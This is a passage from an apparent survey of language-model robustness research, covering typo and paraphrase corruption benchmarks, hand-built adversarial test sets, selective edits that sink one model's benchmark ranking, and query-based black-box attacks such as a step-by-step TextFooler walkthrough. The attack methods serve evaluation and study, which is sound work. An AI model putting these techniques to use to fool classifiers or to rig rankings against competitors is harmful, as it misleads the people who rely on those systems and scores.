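Letter errors designed for English don't represent mistakes well in languages that people type differently. Japanese writers usually type a word's sound in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor converts it to Japanese characters, so one slip can change the whole word. Someone who means to type "sanka" (participation) but types "sanak" may get two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

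Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated five types of these errors in 384 multiple-choice questions. They changed 10% of the characters or words that each type could affect and tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
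| Two keystrokes in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word partly converted to Japanese characters | 60.9% |
| Letters and digits in the wide Japanese form | 61.0% |

The errors that turned words into nonsense hurt performance the most. Replacing words with others that sound the same had very little effect, even when the new word was absurd. In one question about game consoles, "currently" became "original sin", and the model still answered correctly, presumably because the rest of the question gave it enough information.

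The last three results may overstate the models' robustness. Mibayashi and Ohshima aimed for at least one error per question, but a question without Latin letters or digits has nothing to convert to the wide form, and the same-sound errors came from a fixed list of words. On the commonsense questions, four models had exactly the same score on the original and on all three of these versions, as would be expected if many of the questions had not changed.

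Small models can also seem robust because their accuracy starts too close to chance to fall far. The weakest of the eleven dropped only 2.1 points with wrong-key typos, but it began at 35.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent corruption test. It tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three of Meta's Llama models and three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU and GPQA (academic knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval, where the model writes a short program, and GSM8K, where it solves a school maths problem.

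They sorted the changes into four groups:

- word-level changes, which are typos, dropped function words such as "the", merged or split words, and extra spaces;
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text;
- additions, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording;
- paraphrases by GPT-4o, which changed the vocabulary, the grammar or both.

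An automated judge found that the riskiest word-level changes removed crucial information in only 5 of 2,400 sampled questions. But the changes are heavy. The typo program has a 50% chance of trying to alter each word. The spacing program has a 10% chance of adding one to ten spaces after any character, which breaks up words and doesn't look much like ordinary typing.

For each group of changes, Romanou and colleagues report the drop caused by the most harmful change, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. For word-level changes, this drop is 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but the most harmful change was not the same for the two models.

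| Word-level change | Drop, Claude Opus 4.5 | Drop, GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Function words dropped | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Mean of the six | 3.22 | 5.53 |

A plain average would therefore have been little more than half as large. Claude's 6.49-point loss came from extra spaces, while typos alone lowered its score by 4.28 points. The comparison between the two models is also uncertain because it uses only six benchmarks. The 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also tested with minimal reasoning, which left it below its full capability. It scored 74.0% on the clean questions, while the much smaller Qwen3 32B scored 81.5%.

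Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores. Claude lost at most 0.38 points and some of the Llama models improved slightly, although GPT-5 lost up to 5.66 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that an LLM's paraphrase may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language. If so, the test underestimates the effect of rewording by people.

Padding had little effect on the two commercial models but a large effect on some of the others. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the text. This loss of 21.6 points is close to the paper's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, though Romanou and colleagues don't tie that figure to a particular result. Tran, citing an earlier version of the paper, gives a maximum of 12%. Some drops were larger, such as the 27.3 points Qwen3 8B lost with quotation marks when the prompt included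 worked examples.

The largest drops were in programming, where a score can fall sharply even when the model understands the task. Llama 3.3 70B solved 47.6% of the HumanEval tasks from clean prompts and 1.8% after word-level changes. The models copied the errors into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, and a program with a space inside a name doesn't run. On GSM8K, the same changes lowered this model's score by only 3.2 points.

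A single kind of corruption also changed the ranking of the six Llama and Qwen3 models in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as changed if any two models trade places, however close their scores, so 63% is not the share of model pairs that switched order. Typos did not change the ranking when scores were averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most, and spaces around punctuation changed them least.

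### Separating difficulty from sensitivity to wording

When a model is tested on many versions of many questions, its results vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the model may answer one version of a question correctly and another wrongly. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation using the law of total variance.

Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For each item (question), take the model's average score over all its versions. Then:

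Var(Y) = (variance of the item averages) + (average variance within an item)

The item part is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the wording part is large if its answer to the same question changes with the wording. The model's brittleness score is the wording part's share of the total.

Suppose a model answers four versions of each of two questions and scores 1, 1, 1, 1 on question A and 1, 0, 1, 0 on question B.

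- Total: six of the eight answers are right, so the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
- Item part: the averages are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.25² = 0.0625.
- Wording part: the variance is 0 within question A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within question B, which averages 0.125.

The two parts add up to 0.1875, and the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or 67%.

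By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most Llama and Qwen3 models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. It accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

The brittleness score is easy to misread because it is a share of the total variance. A model that always gets two of four questions right and one wrong, and gets the fourth right in half of its versions, has a brittleness score of 27%. If it starts always getting the third question right as well, the score rises to 57%, although the model is no more sensitive to wording than before. The score rises because the variance between questions has shrunk, so the unchanged variance from wording is a larger share of the total. Comparing brittleness scores therefore makes sense only alongside the accuracies or the absolute variances.

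Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the wording part also includes any variation between repeated answers to identical text. They therefore treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording. They also note that the score depends on the changes in the test, and that harsher changes would raise it for every model.

### Fluent changes against letter errors

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that models coped better with letter errors than with fluent, grammatical changes. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of small edits to items from six tasks, and people checked the results and updated the correct answer where an edit had changed it. This left about 100 items for each kind of edit in each task.

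Their score is the percentage of items on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It counts changes in both directions, which can cancel out when only the drop in accuracy is measured. The table shows averages over eight models for working out whom a pronoun refers to, and over five LLMs for the other two tasks.

| Edit | Pronouns | School maths | Following instructions |
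|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Active to passive voice | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Casual style | 15.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Negation | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

Negation was the hardest edit in two of these tasks and nearly the hardest in the third. However, adding a "not" to a maths problem often changes its solution, so negation isn't a corruption in the sense of a harmless everyday change. A model that fails on it has usually missed a change in meaning, which is a different fault from being thrown off by a typo. The passive voice, casual style and dialect are fairer to compare with spelling errors because they usually leave the answer the same, and they also did more harm than spelling errors.

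Which changes matter most depends on the task. For picking out names of people, places and organisations, capitalisation (11.5) mattered more than negation (7.4), because capital letters help to identify names. Replacing names with ones from less familiar regions had the largest effect (25.8), but in most of those cases the models did better after the change. The score still counts these improvements as a lack of robustness, because the answer shouldn't depend on the name.

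In Brittlebench, typos usually lowered performance, but paraphrases hardly did. These results disagree with FLUKE's, probably in part because the number of errors added to the text varies greatly between tests.

| Test | Amount of letter errors |
|---|---|
| Otmakhova and colleagues | A minimal edit, such as one missing letter |
| HELM | Each word with a probability of 10% |
| Mibayashi and Ohshima | 10% of the characters or words the error can affect |
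| Kodavali and Singh | 10%, 30% or 50% of words |
| Romanou and colleagues | Each word with a probability of 50% |
| Belinkov and Bisk, keyboard slips | Every word |

Typo tests range from one missing letter to errors in half of all words. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily. Recent models seem to handle a few typos well but do much worse with many. Rewordings also differ, since a change to Singlish takes a text away from standard English, while a paraphrase by GPT-4o may bring it closer. The two studies therefore don't establish whether typos or rewording are worse in general.

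The effect of model size also depends on the kind of change. On school maths, Otmakhova and colleagues found that spelling errors changed the result on 10% of items for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but only 2% for the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion. Negation changed the result on 22%, 17% and 18% of items, respectively. Size helped less at Brittlebench's much higher rate of typos, where Qwen3 lost 9.3 points with 4 billion parameters and 7.5 with 32 billion.

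### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to work out what a garbled word was meant to be. Romanou and colleagues tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used three word-level changes: typos, dropped function words and extra spaces.

| | Clean questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
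| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning improved accuracy on both sets of questions but reduced the drop by only 0.41 points. The altered questions also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, which may be why reasoning didn't reduce the drop further.

These drops are much smaller than in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points from 78.6%. The reasoning comparison left out questions where a program couldn't extract the model's answer, and it may also have weighted the benchmarks differently. Some of the loss in the main results could therefore come from answers the scoring program couldn't read rather than from wrong answers.

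Other comparisons are mixed. Otmakhova and colleagues found that the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were more stable than ordinary LLMs on school maths. They were less stable at picking out names, with scores of 9.3 and 13.0 (higher is less stable), compared with 6.4 to 7.5 for the three ordinary LLMs. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect brought no consistent gain. In the Japanese study, wrong-key typos lowered the three reasoning models' scores by 8.4 points on average and the other eight models' scores by about 6. However, some of those eight started from lower scores, and the output length limit may have cut off some of the reasoning models' answers.

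GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and several newer generations have followed. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on *Humanity's First Exam* was much lower at a low reasoning setting, so reasoning may matter more for reliability than these comparisons imply. However, that test varies the content of clean questions, and a model could become more consistent on them without getting better at reading typos.

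## Test sets designed against a particular dataset

Designers of dataset-specific attacks study how people built a dataset, or how its task works, and write items that a model will get wrong if it has learned patterns specific to the dataset instead of the task. This takes more preparation than adding typos, which a tester can do to almost any text without knowing where it came from. The designers don't need to know anything about the model, so they can give the same items to every model.

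### Shortcuts based on shared words

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models on SQuAD, a dataset where the answer to each question is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. They suspected that the models' answers depended on finding a sentence that shared words with the question. One question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage names John Elway. Jia and Liang added a final sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". A leading model then changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

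A program drafted these sentences. It replaced key words in the question with antonyms or similar names and numbers, so that the new sentence would not answer the original question. It then chose a fake answer of the right type, such as a person's name, and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

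Sixteen models had an average F1 score of 75.4 out of 100 on the original passages. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The average fell to 46.6 when Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, and to 36.4 when they tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most harmful. Only the random version needs no access to the model. Adding a random sentence lowered people's scores much less than the models', from 92.6 to 89.2.

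For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. The models did not respond to differences that mattered, such as "Champ Bowl" instead of "Super Bowl". Typos expose the opposite weakness, which is sensitivity to changes that don't matter.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for a similar shortcut in natural language inference. In MNLI's training data, when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. The paper counted 2,158 examples that fit this pattern and 261 that broke it. A model could therefore do well on such examples by always answering "implied".

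The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". A model that predicted entailment whenever the words overlapped would get all of one half right and all of the other half wrong. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, so the two halves need separate scores.

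Four models trained on MNLI came close to this pattern. They were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it didn't. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, but 0% on pairs that swapped the two people, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowd workers were right 76% of the time, with similar accuracy whether or not the shortcut worked, and three linguists averaged 97%.

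Neither design is easy to use on other tasks. Adding a sentence to a SQuAD passage leaves the answer unchanged only because the answer is elsewhere in the passage, and HANS only works for tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. When Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied existing attacks to several tasks in *Adversarial GLUE*, they couldn't safely add distracting text to a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, because it might change the answer. They did reuse Jia and Liang's sentences in a task closely related to SQuAD, which asks whether a sentence answers a question.

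### Small edits that change the answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset creators also write difficult variants of their test items. To build a contrast set, they make small edits to test items, usually in ways that change the correct answer. In one negative film review, the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, which also changes a few other phrases, the film "creates a deep connection" and the correct label is positive. A model that relies on accidental patterns in the unchanged wording will tend to repeat its original answer.

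Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes. The table shows four of the results, each for a model that was among the best at the time.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
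| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last column is a worst-case score because it counts a set as correct only if the model is right on the original and every edit. Each IMDb set has just one edit, and 77.8% is about as low as the score could be given the two accuracies. The model therefore almost never got both versions wrong, and when it failed on a set, it usually gave both versions the same label.

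Some of the edited items may be harder. People did about as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% and 94.3%). But on Quoref, a reading test, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so added difficulty could explain part of the model's drop.

Unlike most attacks, contrast sets use edits that are meant to change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues also wrote the edits without looking at a model's output, which would have biased them towards that model's peculiarities. A low score shows that a model has missed something the dataset was supposed to test, but a high score is weaker evidence because a contrast set contains only a few of the possible edits.

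### People trying to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct", and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but fooled a model. The workers saw the model's confidence in each label and could try up to five times, or ten in later rounds. At least two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model.

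In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral, meaning neither supported nor contradicted by the passage.

Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of data. After each round, they trained a stronger opponent on the new items.

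| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Stronger RoBERTa models |
| Hypotheses that fooled it and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per checked success | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

Round 3 added news, fiction and other sources to the Wikipedia passages, which may be why its success rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%.

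The test sets contain only hypotheses that fooled the opponent, so BERT's accuracy on the first round's test set was 0% by design. That figure doesn't measure how often BERT fails in general.

### Adversarial GLUE and its filter

GLUE is a collection of language tasks that became a standard way to compare models in the late 2010s. Wang, Xu and colleagues made an adversarial version of five of its tasks, with 4,978 test items from 14 attack methods. Some methods replace words with typos or near-synonyms, while others rephrase the sentence or add distractions such as a random web address. The set also includes earlier items from Adversarial NLI and the SQuAD attack. Many of the automatic methods search for edits that fool a particular model, but the finished set is fixed and can be used to test any model.

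Wang and colleagues ran the word-changing and rephrasing attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and kept only edits that made all three predict the wrong label. Word-level edits also had to change no more than 15% of the words, and rephrased sentences had to stay close to the original meaning according to an automatic score. Five people then labeled each remaining item, which stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

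About 90% of the successful edits failed one of these checks; averages ranged from 86% for film reviews to 96% for question pairs. TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program, had a success rate of 95.4% on film reviews before filtering and 9.0% after.

Wang and colleagues' detailed figures don't support the explanation in their abstract, that the 90% was due to edits that changed the meaning or misled people. Automatic checks removed 60% to 80% of the edits before anyone judged them, partly because many didn't fool all three models. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the judges disagreed and 20% to 30% because the answer had changed, so people rejected roughly half or more of the edits they saw. The researchers assumed that the distractions and human-written items, about 35% of the final set, were valid and didn't filter them.

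Six leading models averaged between 85.8 and 93.2 on GLUE, but only 33.7 to 60.9 on the adversarial version. ELECTRA fell from first place, with 93.2, to fifth, with 41.7.

Most of the test items had already fooled three other models, so ELECTRA's score measures how often those failures also affect it. The drop of 51.5 points therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could flip half of ELECTRA's answers. The attacks rarely produced such items. On film reviews, the average attack found an edit that passed the filter for only 6.5% of the reviews that the models it targeted had originally labelled correctly.

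### Altered maths problems

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the school maths benchmark GSM8K into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was near the top of the range of scores on the new versions, or above it. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had been in the models' training data, although the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B fell very little on the new versions.

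Each problem in the GSM-NoOp test set has an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. All the models did worse on these problems. Phi-3-mini's performance fell by more than 65%, and even the performance of o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, dropped significantly.

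In two other sets, the added clauses do affect the answer. For example, a 60-minute phone call costs $31 if the price is 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents after that. If an added clause lowers the price to 30 cents after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. *LPDS* (2026), a newer test built from the same templates, describes these clauses as irrelevant, but they make the problem longer and harder, so lower scores on these two sets are not evidence of the same weakness as errors on the kiwi problem.

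Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and couldn't reason logically. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, questioned the statistical basis for this by retesting 20 of the models on the changed names and numbers. The 50 versions of a problem are closely related, so they gave each problem its own baseline difficulty:

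log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline of the problem + β × V

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. A negative β means the new versions are harder. To estimate the uncertainty in β, they repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 problems. The effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Arithmetic with larger numbers could therefore explain some of the drop.

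A drop can be real without being statistically significant, especially in a comparison with only 100 original problems. But the new analysis undermines the claim that changed numbers hurt models in general. It doesn't affect the kiwi result, because Długosz and colleagues didn't test irrelevant clauses. They also left out closed models and recent ones, and all their models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

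The closest evidence for current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, where Gemini 4 Carbon, with high reasoning effort, got nearly all the families of maths and rule-following questions right. The best models therefore seem able to handle most changes to simple problems if they reason for long enough, although the exam doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant clauses.

### Edits that lower one model's score

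Altered benchmarks can also make a particular model look bad. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They searched for changes to the question or instructions that made one model fail while the others still answered correctly.

Word swaps aimed at Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 69% to 71%. Another experiment reversed the ranking of two models from the same family. Qwen2-7B fell from 74% to 58%, while the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%.

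Attacks that did not have to spare other models were less selective. Word swaps aimed at Qwen2-7B lowered its score by 22 points, but also lowered the other two models' scores by 8 and 9 points. Paraphrases could be selective too. Dubrovsky and colleagues trained another language model to write paraphrases, which reduced the accuracy of their target, Qwen2.5-7B, from 81% to 71%.

The search checked each edit against the same models that appear in the results, so it is unclear whether a model outside the search would also be spared. The models were small, and the researchers had access to their answer probabilities. But someone who wanted to damage a competitor's ranking would only need to spare the other models in that ranking. They could then publish the edited questions as an ordinary robustness test, with no sign of how they chose them. Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits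 and regularly replacing the questions.

### Do these test sets stay useful?

A test set built from one model's failures can quickly become easier for newer models. BERT scored 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI, but RoBERTa, trained on the same two inference datasets, scored 47.6%. Guessing would give about 33%. A high score on an old set shows that a model avoids its predecessors' mistakes, but the model may still have weaknesses that nobody was looking for when the set was made.

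Published sets can also become training data. Jia and Liang retrained one model on automatically generated distracting sentences, and its score under the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the extra sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

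Training on a test's patterns sometimes teaches a more general skill. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on a separate dataset with different vocabulary and sentence types. But the improvement didn't extend to every new case. When they left some HANS patterns out of training, BERT scored 0% on one of them.

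Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train on. Wang and colleagues published only a small development set and asked developers to submit their models for testing on the rest. Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic can produce new questions as needed, but a developer could still train a model on the templates. Changing the attack, as Jia and Liang did, better tests whether a model has learned only the published pattern.

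Selecting items that one model got wrong also makes comparisons with that model unfair. The table shows two models that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data, which included all three rounds.

| | MNLI | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

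RoBERTa did better on MNLI and on the items written against BERT, but worse on those written against RoBERTa. The difference in round 2 could be due to chance. The 3.9-point difference in round 3 is almost twice its standard error, so it is stronger but not conclusive evidence of bias.

Selecting examples against a more varied group of models would reduce this bias, as Nie and colleagues suggest, and contrast sets avoid it by not using a model. Wang and colleagues required each automatic edit to fool three models, but all three were versions of BERT or RoBERTa. This didn't always put those models at a disadvantage, since ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa on the finished set.

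Nie and colleagues' main answer to the ageing of test sets is to keep collecting new rounds of items. Each round can target the weaknesses of the latest models, and its items can help train the next model that writers try to fool. In their experiments, training on all three rounds raised BERT's score on round 1 from 0% to 57.2% and lowered its MNLI score by only about a point. But people have to spend time writing and checking new items, and scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. To measure progress, testers also have to run the older models on each new round and leave out any model that the round's writers were trying to fool.

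## Attacks that only see the model's answers

A black-box attack produces new test items for one particular model, unlike a fixed test set, which gives every model the same items. The attacker sends the model an altered text, called a query, and uses the reply to decide what to alter next. The attacker needs no access to the model's code or parameters, so the method works on models that companies offer only over the internet.

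Score-based (or soft-label) attacks get a score with every reply, usually the probability that the model gives each label. Decision-based (or hard-label) attacks get only the final answer. The names vary between papers. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) calls attacks that use scores "grey-box" and reserves "black-box" for answer-only attacks.

### How TextFooler searches

TextFooler, the program that turned "clever bits" into "clever smithereens", is score-based. It starts by measuring how much each word matters to the model. If F(X) is the probability that the model gives the correct label of a text X, the importance of a word w is:

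I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

If deleting a word is enough to change the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability, which moves that word up the list. *Is BERT Really Robust?* describes the rest of the search:

1. Skip very common words such as "the" and "when", and take the most important word that remains.
2. List up to 50 near-synonyms for it.
3. Reject any that are a different part of speech, or that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate model that scores similarity.
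4. Query the model with each remaining candidate in place.
5. If any candidate changes the label, return the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original in meaning, and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability, and move on to the next word.

Suppose a model labels the sentence "A slow start but a superb and moving finale" positive with a probability of 0.90. The numbers in this example are invented.

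| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| moving | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| finale | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| start | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The search begins with "superb" and continues with "moving".

| Word | Candidate | Probability of "positive" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superbly | not queried | Wrong part of speech |
| superb | excellent | 0.92 | |
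| superb | magnificent | 0.84 | |
| superb | sumptuous | 0.66 | Kept |
| moving | relocating | not queried | Meaning too different |
| moving | touching | 0.61 | |
| moving | stirring | 0.44 | Changes the label, similarity 0.90 |
| moving | poignant | 0.47 | Changes the label, similarity 0.93; chosen |

The result is "A slow start but a sumptuous and poignant finale", which the model labels negative. "Stirring" would have lowered the probability further, but "poignant" is closer in meaning to the word it replaced. The search took 16 queries: one for the original sentence, nine for the deletions (including the four common words) and six for the replacements.

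TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, using an average of 166 queries per sentence. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with an average of 1,134 queries per review. Longer texts need more queries partly because the ranking step uses one query per word.

### Better replacements and cheaper rankings

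*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its replacements from BERT, which can produce words that fit the context. The attack ranks words by hiding each one in turn instead of deleting it, but leaves the word visible when generating replacements, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT also tends to produce antonyms, so the attack uses a dictionary to filter them out for sentiment tasks.

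On Yelp business reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 5.1%, using 273 queries per review and changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler reduced it to 6.6%, but used 743 queries and changed 12.8% of the words. TextFooler was stronger when the attacks altered the hypotheses in SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions. It reduced accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack, but used 60 queries where BERT-Attack used 16.

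Attacks can also use fewer queries to rank the words. One existing method removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal does more damage, and repeats this until one word is left. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) found that this method can miss important words and doesn't always save queries. Their best variant first finds the most influential sentence, then tests smaller pieces of it, and switches to single words once a piece is short enough.

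Successful attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, needed an average of 362 queries per IMDB review with this variant, 425 with word-by-word ranking and 484 with halving. The paper's headline saving of about 26% is relative to halving, and the saving over the usual word-by-word method is about 15%. The savings were smaller with Llama 3, where the paper's best method reduced the average only from 430 to 415 queries, with the same 98% success rate.

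### When the model returns only a label

In the invented example, the model still answers "positive" whichever single word is deleted. An attacker who sees the scores learns that "superb" matters most, but one who sees only the labels doesn't learn which word to change first. Most small edits leave the label unchanged, so this attacker can't tell which edits are useful.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, avoided this problem by searching in the opposite direction. Their program replaces words with random synonyms until the model gives a wrong answer or 30% of the words have changed. It then puts original words back, as long as the answer stays wrong.

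The program refines what remains with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It makes variants of the altered text, combines parts of them, discards any that the model labels correctly, and favours those closest in meaning to the original. It needs a separate measure of similarity to guide the search because the labels only show whether a text still fools the model. Checking the variants one by one takes many queries.

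*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. It repeatedly hides random words and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. It looks for a small group of words that nearly always preserve the answer when left visible, whatever else is hidden. For the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", this group was "great" and "character". The attack then replaces those words with synonyms. The model still returns only a label each time, but the share of unchanged labels works as a rough score, which takes repeated queries to estimate.

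An attacker who sees only an LLM's answers can also ask it how confident it is. Formento and colleagues asked models for several guesses and a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest", then converted the replies into an estimated probability. Their attack keeps any synonym that lowers this estimate. They compared it with SSPAttack, an earlier answer-only method, on Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Success, asking for confidence | Success, SSPAttack | Queries per success, asking for confidence | Queries per success, SSPAttack |
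|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 19.7% | 9.7% | 26 | 83 |
| News topics (AG News) | 30.7% | 26.7% | 42 | 153 |
| Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11 | 20 |

The high success rate on StrategyQA may reflect a weak model as well as a strong attack. Llama 3 8B answered only 60.2% of those questions correctly before the attack, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its correct answers were probably easy to overturn. The query counts also understate how much work the attack takes, because each confidence estimate on the film and news tasks involves 20 guesses. On SST-2, the whole run took 17.5 hours, while TextHoaxer, another answer-only attack, took 6.5 hours and succeeded on 8.4% of items.

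Most attacks that use only a model's answers still change individual words and target a single model. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack that instead rewrites whole sentences to mislead systems that retrieve documents and then draw a conclusion from them.

### What a query budget buys

Queries cost money, and sending many similar texts can expose an attacker, so recent papers limit the number of queries per text. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own answer-only attack, also called LBA, with several others on a BERT model. The attack starts from a heavily altered text, as Maheshwary and colleagues' attack does, but keeps a tally of which word positions have most often produced wrong answers. The table gives success rates on MR, with the share of words changed in brackets.

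| Queries allowed | TextFooler (uses scores) | Maheshwary and colleagues' attack (answers only) | LBA (answers only) |
|---|---|---|---|
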